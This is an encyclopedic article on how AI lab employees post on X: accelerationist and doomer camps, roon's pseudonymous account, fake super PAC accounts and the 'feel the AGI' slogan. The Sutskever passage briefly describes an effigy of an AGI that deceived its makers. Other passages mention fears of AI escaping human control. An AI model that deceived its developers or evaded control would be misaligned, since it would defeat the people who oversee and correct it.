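# Social media culture of AI lab employees and accelerationist memes

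## Who posts, where, and the argument over speed

Employees of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have a public culture of their own, mostly on X, formerly Twitter. Researchers, engineers and chief executives post there, some under pseudonyms. They share slogans, jokes, profile tags and hints about unreleased models. Some of this material comes from accelerationism, the view that companies should develop AI as fast as they can because speed does more good than harm. Journalists, investors and officials read the posts for news, and sometimes for clues about how seriously a company takes the dangers of its work.

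### Frontier labs and AGI

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The industry calls them labs, but they are large commercial firms with sales and product teams as well as researchers. SB 53, a California law on AI safety, uses a more exact term, "frontier developer". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that this means anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that a "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

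Several of these companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but there is no agreed precise definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" instead grades a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), that scheme places frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserves a higher level, "Competent AGI", for what most people had meant by the term. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the definitions do not converge because many of them come from the companies, and each tends to follow the features of the company's own best model.

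The vagueness had practical effects in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" just before closing a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. A lab employee who posts that AGI is close may therefore mean any of several things, and a reader cannot check the claim until the employee specifies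 which.

### The dispute

Accelerationists expect AI to cure diseases and make societies richer, so they see delay itself as a harm. They also tend to think that rules to slow development would leave the technology in a few hands or give a rival country the lead. Some put "e/acc" (effective accelerationism) in their profiles, and they call their opponents "doomers" or "decels". Those opponents fear that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. They want slower development at least until someone knows how to prevent this.

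Much of the argument is about what would happen if one company stopped. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would otherwise get there first. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. He did not resign, but he replied on X that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

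So the two camps are not simply those who build AI and those who object to it. A person can share the doomers' estimate of the danger and still work at a frontier lab, believing it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one. OpenAI's charter already expressed concern about a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for precautions, and it promised that the company would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. More than 1,100 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for tools that could slow all the companies together.

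*Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on 6 September 2026, the same day as Huang's post. Huang's enthusiasm is easy to attribute to commercial interest, since he sells the chips. The chief scientist's warning is harder to explain that way because it concerned the work his employer sells.

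### Why the industry talks on X

In January 2026, X had 125 million daily mobile users, fewer than the 141.5 million on Meta's Threads, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb that Axios cited in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* in September 2026. People interested in AI are a tiny part of X's audience, but Axios likened the site to the industry's live group chat, where model releases, research papers, hiring moves and resignations circulate before the rest of the press reports them.

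Researchers and technology executives were already an influential group on Twitter when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. He paid $44 billion, more than eight times its revenue of the previous year according to *Elon Musk vs the woke mind virus* (Slobodian and Tarnoff, 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Axios observed that the people who then began to race each other were already connected on the platform. Anyone who moved elsewhere would have had to persuade the others to follow.

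Who reads a post also matters more than how many people read it. Axios wrote in *X's enduring gravitational pull*, an article about executives who joined or returned to X in July 2026, that a communicator most wants the audience that can sway headlines, markets and policy. Coxon's resignation is an extreme case. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Gambling with our lives* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported 100 million views, which is the safer wording because one person can account for several views. Within a day, Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

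X is hard to interpret because so much happens there at once. Herrman (2026), in *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom*, an article for *New York Magazine*, described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, teasing products, mocking competitors and posting cryptic remarks. On the same site, chief executives feud, scientists argue about theory, start-ups negotiate deals in private messages, and anonymous rumours spread. The same person can post a product announcement and a joke an hour apart, in the same format. Herrman also reported a memo in which Altman warned staff, after advances by Google, to expect "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". "Vibes" here means the prevailing mood about a company, and Herrman argued that in AI this mood consists largely of posts on X. The site also belongs to a competitor, since Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired it. xAI's model, Grok, can read the timelines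 of users who connect their accounts.

### "Twitter vibes": an account from inside OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and described his time there three weeks after leaving, in *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025). He wrote that the company paid a lot of attention to Twitter, and that if a post about OpenAI went viral, somebody there would probably read it and take it into account. A friend of his had joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes", which French-Owen thought was perhaps not so wrong for a consumer company. He said OpenAI still had plenty of data on usage and growth, but the vibes mattered equally.

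He also described the company as very secretive. He could not tell outsiders in any detail what he was working on, and he regularly saw news stories about the company before it had told its own staff. Because the company watches public talk closely but says little officially, outsiders have good reason to study what its employees let slip.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the same day that French-Owen's post was full of detail about OpenAI's culture that he had not seen anywhere else (Willison, 2025). The account is valuable because such detail is scarce, but for the same reason it should not be relied on too heavily. French-Owen himself called it his "little window". He helped to launch Codex, a coding agent his team built in seven weeks, and people launching a product have an obvious motive to watch what users say about it. He warned that there was no single OpenAI experience,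 since research, product and sales teams worked to different timescales. During his year there, the staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000.

French-Owen's post is decent evidence that people around OpenAI's consumer products followed Twitter closely in 2024 and 2025. It is much weaker evidence about how research leaders decide what to train or when to hold a model back, and it is no evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It is also more about reading Twitter than posting on it. French-Owen says he kept fairly quiet about having joined OpenAI, and he is unlikely to have been the only one, so employees who post a lot may not be typical of those who don't.

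### Five kinds of speaker

Accounts that post about a lab differ in what a reader can know about the speaker and in who is accountable for a false statement.

Company accounts carry official statements. Late on 21 November 2023, California time, OpenAI's account announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, days after the board had dismissed him. Such posts are good evidence of what a company will stand behind, but not of what anyone there thinks. One communications adviser told Axios that leaders on X should sound like themselves, "not like a corporate account".

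Executives follow that advice, and their posts carry much of the company's authority but are less cautious than its official statements. Huang, who runs Nvidia, a supplier to the labs, made the decision to join X himself, according to a company spokesperson. When he announced that AGI had arrived, he first wrote that Astra had trained on 300,000 Nvidia chips. He then deleted the post and gave the figure as 100,000, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

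Employees who post under their own names risk their reputations but usually speak only for themselves. Hours before OpenAI announced Altman's return, Chelsea Voss, an engineer there since 2019, published a thread supporting him and Brockman. Voss (2023) wrote that the two had repeatedly earned her trust over four years. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is another example of a post by a named employee. Such employees have reason to be tactful because colleagues can contradict them and employers can punish them. A statement that embarrasses the employer, like Hubinger's, is therefore stronger evidence of sincere belief than praise is, though praise can also be sincere.

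Some AI lab employees post under a lasting pseudonym, and readers know which lab they work for. The best-known example is "roon", who has worked at OpenAI. Because the name stays the same, readers can compare new posts with old ones. They cannot always tell what job the person does, which makes it harder to judge how much that person is in a position to know.

The last group is anonymous accounts that only claim inside knowledge. One is "Jimmy Apples", which became known in 2023 for rumours about OpenAI and whose owner has not publicly shown any connection with the company. A correct prediction does not prove that an account belongs to an insider. French-Owen mentions that a number of Twitter users run automated programs to detect OpenAI's upcoming features, so an outsider can look well informed. Confirmation has to come from another source, such as the employer or a colleague who posts under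 a real name.

### Timeline

- **2022:** The first posts under the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, appear online.
- **October 2022:** Musk completes his purchase of Twitter. OpenAI releases ChatGPT the following month.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman. Employees argue his case on X, and he returns within days.
- **July 2025:** French-Owen publishes his account of OpenAI, with the joke about "twitter vibes".
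- **July 2026:** Huang writes his first post on X, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, returns to an account that he had barely used since 2009.
- **28 July 2026:** Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports the petition by lab employees for the means to pace AI development. The petition's own page, *Pacing the Frontier*, later lists 1,171 signatories.

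## Pseudonymous accounts run by lab employees

A pseudonymous insider account, such as roon's, is one that uses a stable invented name, gives readers good reason to believe that the writer works at a particular lab, and publishes posts without the employer's prior approval.

That last condition is the hardest to check. An account fits the definition if the company knows about it and merely tolerates it, but it would be unlabeled publicity if the company cleared the posts or suggested what to write. Outsiders can seldom tell which is happening. About the best they can do is look for posts the company would have preferred not to see.

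An insider account has a stable name and may never reveal a secret, whereas an anonymous leaker shares information the company wants kept private and tries to leave no lasting identity. Parody accounts often have stable names too, but the joke works only if readers can tell that the name is false, and nobody should take the posts as testimony. A paid fake account uses an invented person to hide that somebody is paying for the opinions.

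At an OpenAI forum event, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, said that most of what Russian "troll farms" posted was ordinary opinion, such as a preference for one candidate. The danger, he said, was that Russians were posing as Americans to fake a consensus. An insider account avoids this harm if the writer discloses their employer, because that is the interest readers most need to know about. Guillaume Verdon's "Beff Jezos" was not a lab employee's account, since Verdon ran a chip start-up rather than working at a frontier lab.

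### roon and the "idle anxiety" post

Roon posts on X as @tszzl. In March 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and is much more worried about AI than roon was, described him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. OpenAI gives that title to both engineers and researchers, so it reveals little about his job. Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told roon that he had hundreds of thousands of followers.

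Roon writes about the arrival of AGI and how a person should live with the prospect, mixing jokes, technical opinion and talk of gods and duty. His profile once carried a version of "the spice must flow", a line associated with the novel *Dune*, in which spice is the drug that makes interstellar travel possible. Mowshowitz, in *Read the Roon*, took it to mean that AI development should go ahead, and thought roon's arguments for this were "some good, some bad and many absurd". He still counted roon among the few opponents worth arguing with, because roon engaged with catastrophic risk instead of dismissing it.

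Around the beginning of March 2024, roon wrote that almost nothing had to change for AGI to arrive. He called worrying about "timelines", or forecasts of when AGI will arrive, "idle anxiety, outside your control", and said people should instead be anxious about ordinary things, such as whether their parents hated them. He added that AGI would still happen if he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman dropped dead. He reasoned that if he felt no control from inside OpenAI, nobody else should feel any.

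The post drew attention largely because he worked at OpenAI. One critic, Tolga Bilge, took it as an admission that the company could not control the speed of the technology it was leading, and called for governments to intervene. The campaign group PauseAI replied that AGI was not inevitable because it depended on very highly paid engineers and an unrestricted supply of complex hardware. Another user, Simeon, claimed that fewer than 200 people at the forefront were irreplaceable and that any one of them could affect the timing.

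Much of this disagreement is about replaceability. If other people would soon do the same work, one engineer who resigns changes very little, and perhaps one company that stops changes little too. But governments, or all the companies acting together, might still have more influence. Roon's example of half of OpenAI dropping dead supports only the claim about individual engineers and single companies.

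Mowshowitz made a similar distinction. He agreed that most people cannot influence AGI and gain nothing by fretting about it, but he rejected the conclusion that nobody can. He argued that skilled people have to build AGI at enormous cost, and that society could plausibly prevent or redirect their work. He even thought that roon could perhaps slow AGI down if he tried.

Leahy was harsher, and accused roon of submitting to a higher power to escape responsibility. Roon conceded that Leahy was "obviously not powerless" and should do what he could for his cause. He said his advice was meant for the majority, who had no insight into whether AGI would end in ruin. His own rule was to find his duty and do it without fretting about the outcome.

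Roon also wrote that he had contacted OpenAI's leadership when a deployment worried him, and added, "In each case I was wrong to worry". Mowshowitz presumed this meant the company had handled those cases well. Leahy saw it as a sign of how readily leadership could reassure him. Roon did not say which deployments he meant or what the leadership had told him, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right. The remark is decent evidence that he raised concerns internally, but it does very little to show that they were unfounded.

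### Was roon an accelerationist?

In the same exchange with Leahy, he wrote that he was not "e/acc", the best-known version of the label, and was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win". He meant the idea that whatever form of intelligence spreads most successfully should prevail.

The "idle anxiety" post also did not make the broader accelerationist case for speed. Someone who expected AGI to be a disaster could have written it out of resignation. But roon called himself generally optimistic about AI, he worked at a company that was building it quickly, and the "spice" line did not call for restraint. The term "accelerationist" therefore fairly described the side his posts tended to help in early 2024, but it described his reasons poorly.

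By the summer of 2026 it no longer fitted even loosely. In July he signed the lab employees' petition on pacing, and the organisers listed him as roon. When an X user admired him for signing under the handle, he replied that he had signed with his real name and the organisers had "decided it's cooler if I'm roon", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), described the signatories as employees with verified identities. If the check covered roon, people outside OpenAI have confirmed that a lab employee runs the account, without publishing his name.

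In October 2026 roon's profile carried a line calling for pacing. This was a long way from "the spice must flow", but his beliefs may have changed less than his profile. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to what roon had claimed about OpenAI in 2024. The signatories concluded from this that governments should help build tools for slowing everyone together, whereas roon had concluded in 2024 that most people should stop worrying. An optimist could sign the petition without contradiction because it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

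Another OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, signed the petition and then addressed "my accelerationist followers", expecting some of them to be unhappy. @viemccoy promised to fight against a permanent pause and expressed solidarity with the followers' hope of eliminating death and disease. Accelerationist followers are evidently a poor guide to whether an employee wants the option to slow down.

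In September 2026 Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, counted roon among OpenAI's employees. On 2 December 2026 there was only speculation that he had left, prompted by an unfollow on X, which is not good evidence of a resignation. Readers may not notice when a pseudonymous insider changes jobs, and may go on treating the insider's old knowledge as current.

### Rumour accounts and "Strawberry"

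In the summer of 2024, several accounts on X implied they had inside knowledge of "Strawberry", the code name of an OpenAI model that could work through problems step by step. The most prominent used strawberry emojis as its display name. Altman encouraged the excitement by posting a photograph of strawberries in a garden, and replied to one of that account's posts.

The account had a stable name and there is no sign that OpenAI approved its posts, but it does not qualify because no public evidence placed its owner at the company. News reports had already published the code name in July, so using it in August required no inside knowledge. Altman replied to one of the account's posts, but he could equally have replied to a stranger. The account would have qualified if OpenAI had confirmed that the owner worked there, whether or not its predictions came true.

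### Fake accounts and a super PAC

In June 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", to Build American AI, a political advocacy non-profit. The two accounts appeared to be on opposite sides of the argument about AI. Build American AI's sister organisation is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

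Technology executives and investors fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that advocates rapid AI development and lighter regulation. The group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The stranger of the two accounts, "John Doomer", replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911", two weeks before an attack on Altman. Other posts called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]" or boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling of data centres. Obsolete recounts that figures associated with the super PAC had blamed such inflammatory language for attacks on Altman. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, an organisation in the same network was connected to an account that used the kind of language its allies condemned.

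The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, went further, writing in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that OpenAI's Jason Kwon and affiliates of the super PAC were almost the only people amplifying the content. It gave no counts to support this. The headline is also stronger than the posts Lorenz and Johnston described, which contain violent imagery and talk of sabotage but no explicit instruction to attack anyone.

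A connection to Build American AI does not establish who wrote or approved the posts. Political groups often buy online campaigns through agencies, which makes responsibility hard to determine. Earlier, in the spring, Johnston had found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used invented AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future responded that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship.

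Neither account was an insider account as defined above. Both had stable names, but there was no evidence that a lab employee wrote either one, and if the non-profit paid for the posts, they were not independent opinions. "John Doomer" also misrepresented whose side it was on, so outsiders who collected its posts as examples of how doomers talk would have learned about the super PAC's network instead.

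OpenAI had already tried to separate itself from the super PAC. On 1 June, the company wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". It also wrote that it had given no money to any super PAC and that employees who took part in politics spoke for themselves, and it criticised astroturfing, which is disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement. Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, previewed the post to staff that day, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). The post came out two days before the report on the fake accounts, so it is a general denial of control and not an answer to that report.

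The denial is plausible, since no public evidence shows OpenAI directing the two accounts. But OpenAI's leaders have close ties to the super PAC Leading the Future. Brockman, the company's president, gave it $25 million, and Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, helped set it up. Lehane says he has no part in its daily decisions. Obsolete reports that in June the head of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI could truthfully say that it does not run an organisation even if some of its leaders have a great deal of influence there.

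### What a pseudonym gives, and what it costs

Roon joined this argument too, writing that it was "definitely a mistake" to equate the super PAC with OpenAI's Global Affairs group, because the two had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that people there regarded the super PAC as OpenAI's real voice, whatever the company's policy staff believed.

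Roon's post was useful to readers because it came from someone inside the company, but they could not tell how a member of the technical staff knew what the policy group thought. He might have spoken to the people concerned or repeated what OpenAI told its employees. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, was more careful in a related exchange under his own name, claiming only that he was "not aware of" a relationship on the company's part. Readers could weigh that claim against his job title. A pseudonym prevents this and also makes it hard to find out whether the writer has a personal stake in the matter.

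A pseudonym lets an employee joke and think aloud without attaching every thought to a legal name. Over time it can become more valuable than the real name, as the petition's organisers evidently thought. It gives little protection from an employer who already knows who is posting, however, and roon's account of taking his worries to OpenAI's leadership suggests that he wasn't hiding his identity there. His wide reach also has drawbacks. After the "idle anxiety" post, he complained of harassment from users with pause emojis in their names. He said that he deletes posts when the risk of misunderstanding is high, not because they contain secrets, but other people's screenshots can keep deleted posts in circulation.

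Pseudonyms are also becoming less effective at hiding people's identities from strangers. Researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, built a system that uses language models to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts, according to AIDirectory's *Researchers show AI can link many pseudonymous accounts to real people*. It is faster and cheaper than many people expect. Someone who has posted for years has left a lot of text for such a system to search, and using the same name throughout earns readers' trust but also links all those posts.

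A popular insider can defend his employer without extra pay, and the employer does not have to answer for what he says. When roon defended OpenAI over the super PAC, the company got a denial from someone many readers already trusted. If the post had gone badly, OpenAI could have said that he spoke only for himself. Teddy Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, similarly observed that when executives donate to politics "in a personal capacity," the company can disown the gift or take credit for it, as convenient. But an insider's posts may not always help the employer. In 2024 roon told a very large audience that OpenAI's own staff could not stop AGI from arriving, and critics promptly used his words to argue for government control.

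## "Feel the AGI": the slogan and its meanings

"Feel the AGI" began as a catchphrase of Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. Someone who feels the AGI treats its arrival as real and close. The public learned of the phrase in November 2023, within days of Altman's dismissal, from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's article *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* in *The Atlantic*. Willison, linking to the article, thought it strongly supported the theory that the dismissal came out of a disagreement over commercial speed and safety research. Many readers therefore first encountered the slogan as a clue to which side Sutskever was on.

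### Chants, an effigy and a bunker

Hao and Warzel reported that Sutskever constantly repeated the phrase "feel the AGI" and led employees in chanting it at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party. Staff had also made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for the company's Slack. The reporters relied on unnamed current and former employees, but the party had many witnesses who could easily have contradicted a false report. Other OpenAI leaders also later used the phrase in public.

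Later writers made the chanting sound more routine. In MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, Will Douglas Heaven wrote that Sutskever "is said to have led" chants at team meetings. A critic in Tech Policy Press wrote that Sutskever led chants "around the office".

Hao and Warzel also cited two unnamed witnesses for the story that Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and set it on fire. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) dates the burning to a company offsite in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. According to *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025), Hao's interview with Mashable, the effigy represented an AGI that OpenAI had built and thought was good, but then discovered was lying. Sutskever said OpenAI's duty was to destroy it. He repeated the burning at a later retreat.

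The bunker story appeared in May 2025 in an *Atlantic* article that Hao adapted from the book. *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, on Slashdot, quoted the article at length. In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was explaining a plan to some new researchers and began, "Once we all get into the bunker", when one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, because governments would want the technology badly and the core scientists would need protection. He added that entering the bunker would be optional.

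One unnamed researcher supplied the wording of that exchange. Two other unnamed sources told Hao that Sutskever commonly mentioned a bunker, but they may not have heard this conversation. Some retellings blurred that distinction. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, wrote that the two others had been present. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, attributed part of the exchange to "people present at the time". Hetzner and Ivanova asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment outside normal hours and received no reply. It is reasonable to believe that Sutskever talked about a bunker more than once, but much harder to say how far, if at all, he acted on the idea.

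### Near, good and faster

A person who uses the slogan may mean that AGI is near, that AGI will be good for people, or that companies should build it faster. These claims are independent. Someone who thinks AGI is near and dangerous has a reason to delay it, and someone who thinks it would be wonderful but is decades away might want to hurry. The belief that AGI is near justifies building it faster only with a further premise, such as that AGI will be good and rushing won't change that, or that someone worse will otherwise build it first.

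Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, told Hao that by 2023 Sutskever believed AGI was imminent. Another person told her the same.

He was much less sure that it would be good. In documentary footage that the *Guardian* released in November 2023, he said the future would be good for the AI regardless, and "it would be nice if it were good for humans as well". The effigy, which represented an AGI that had fooled its makers, reflected the same doubt. By mid-2023 he was spending half his time on safety, after years spent mostly on making AI more capable. According to Hao, he struck people around him as "both boomer and doomer", more excited and more afraid than before.

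Sutskever rejected speed that outran safety, but he does not seem to have objected to speed as such. He burned an effigy to remind colleagues that they might have to destroy their own product, which an unconditional accelerationist would not do. He also told three board members that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", and then helped to dismiss him. But Hao's sources said Sutskever resented Altman's conduct partly because it was slowing research down. When he started his own company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024, the company promised in its founding statement to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

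Jan Leike more clearly used the slogan to ask for care. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he criticised the company on X for hurrying, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In the same thread he told OpenAI's staff to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their work deserved. He meant that AGI was near, but he did not assume it would go well.

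Other people at the labs feel both fear and hope without settling on a view about speed. The writer Jasmine Sun, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, said it was not uncommon for lab researchers to see perhaps a 10% chance that AI would kill everybody. When she asked why they built it anyway, the more common answer was that the risks were real but success would mean an end to disease and a better world than any before. Such a researcher believes AGI *could* be very good, which is a weaker claim than saying it will be.

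### The phrase outside OpenAI

The best-known use of the slogan is in a product announcement by Altman. On 17 February 2025 he wrote on X that trying GPT-4.5, then unreleased, had been "much more of a 'feel the AGI' moment among high-taste testers" than he expected. BGR pointed out that four weeks earlier he had asked followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. His quotation marks suggest that he expected readers to know the phrase.

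Altman's post only weakly implies that AGI is near, because he was describing how a model felt to selected testers. He did not argue that AGI would be good or that anyone should speed up its development. Unlike Leike, he was also promoting a product.

When GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February, Altman left the slogan out of his launch message. He called the model a different kind of intelligence, warned that it would not excel on benchmarks, and said it was the first AI that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. Fortune (2025) saw the launch only as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to stay in front. *With GPT-4.5, OpenAI Trips Over Its Own AGI Ambitions* reported that the model wrote much better headlines than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, saw advantages in taste and verbal intelligence but advised against using it for code or problems that needed step-by-step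 reasoning. The testers may well have felt what Altman said they felt, but a model's unusual taste in writing is poor evidence about when AI will match people at most intellectual work.

Altman used the phrase again on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf. He wrote that watching it plan and carry out complex tasks was "a real 'feel the agi' moment" for him. The ability to carry out long tasks is a better reason to think AGI is near than pleasant conversation is, since such tasks are much of what people are paid to do. The same day, he warned users that the agent was experimental and that they should not yet trust it with high-stakes work.

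By then the phrase had spread well beyond the labs. In March 2025 Kevin Roose wrote a *New York Times* column, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready". Its web address, as cited in an AI Now Institute critique of AGI as a myth, contains the words "why I'm feeling the AGI". Roose was warning that AGI was near. Fans of the labs often use the phrase to react to a demonstration, when it may mean little more than "I am impressed". Critics use it to mock believers, as in the "Feel The AGI" above Al-Sibai's article about the bunker and Heaven's "Are you feeling it?"

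In 2026 Altman said openly that AGI being near need not mean developing it faster. In September he told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). In November he and Brockman called for the labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). He did not use the slogan in either case, but these statements are hard to reconcile with reading his 2025 "feel the AGI" posts as a call for speed.

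### Is it a religion?

Several writers have said that the chanting, the burnt figure and the refuge for the chosen few look religious. Hao told Democracy Now! that "quasi-religious movements" had developed in Silicon Valley around AGI. The researcher who described the bunker conversation told her that some people, Sutskever among them, believed building AGI would "bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture." The word was the researcher's, and nobody has reported Sutskever using it. Heaven compared talk of AGI with the Second Coming and with the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members expected a UFO to collect them. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes the anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen, who saw "forms of magical thinking" in the popular imagination around AGI. His remark was about the wider public, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's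 researchers.

In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that the Doomers and their accelerationist opponents, known as the Boomers, were "preaching from the same bible". In her account, they disagreed over whether AGI would bring heaven or hell, but both treated it as an increasingly foregone conclusion and claimed a moral right to control its development.

This may simply have been office humour. Technology companies often have slogans and odd ceremonies, and many people in the San Francisco Bay Area go to Burning Man, a desert festival that ends with burning a giant wooden figure. Engineers who turn their chief scientist's catchphrase into a Slack emoji are probably teasing him a little. The offer of an optional place in a bunker also sounds like a joke.

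Humour explains the emoji better than it explains Sutskever, who brought up the bunker often enough for three people to mention it and gave a practical reason for it. Hao at first thought the talk of utopia and doom was rhetoric, and she knew the sceptics' argument that it helped companies sell products by making AI look powerful. She changed her mind after meeting employees who spoke of a perfect world with "wide-eyed wonder" and others whose voices shook with fear. She also noticed that people she interviewed over several years came to use more religious language. She compared this to *Dune*, the novel behind roon's "spice" line, in which a character comes to believe a myth that his mother built around him. Her interviews are good evidence that some staff were sincere, but they cannot show how many of the people chanting at the party were.

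Sutskever's conviction could be sincere without being religious. It also rested on a research bet that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, would keep working. For several years, scaling consistently produced better models. On this reading, "feel the AGI" was a way of telling researchers to trust the trend even when the current model still made silly mistakes.

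If it was a bet, Sutskever later revised it. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But he said the data for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, would run out. He did not believe that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he thought today's models generalised "dramatically worse than people". He therefore saw the field returning to research, "just with big computers".

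GPT-4.5 had already raised the same doubt. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, pointed out that o1, a model trained to reason step by step, beat it on most problems. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), he concluded that pre-training was not the best use of computing power that year, though he did not think it was dead. GPT-4.5 had given Altman's testers their "feel the AGI" moment, but it was rather weak evidence for the original bet on pre-training. The companies moved much of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores. The models of 2026 showed that anyone who took Sutskever's caution to mean progress was about to stall was wrong.

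Sutskever also told Patel that the word "scaling" was an example of how language affects thought, because everybody knew what to do from that one word. "Feel the AGI" doesn't specify what to do, which helps explain why Leike could use it to ask for caution and Altman to promote a product. Sutskever had changed his mind about how to reach AGI but still believed in it. In the same interview, he said he expected AI to have a very strong effect on the economy, and he put a system that could learn as well as a person 5 to 20 years away. Both those who call him a prophet and those who call him a scientist can find support in what he said.

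## "e/acc" in profiles and usernames

Some X users put a tag next to their name, where it appears with every post, to show how fast they think AI should be developed. The best-known tag is "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism and pronounced "ee-ack". A few pseudonymous Twitter users invented it in 2022, and by the end of 2023 prominent investors were displaying it. People have taken it to mean anything from ordinary optimism about technology to the replacement of humanity by machines.

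### A joke name and two newsletters

The "/acc" suffix is older than the e/acc movement. Earlier accelerationism derives mainly from the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote that capitalism and AI would drive each other towards a "techno-capital singularity", after which people could no longer contain technology. According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, his readers on Twitter had already split into camps such as "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional").

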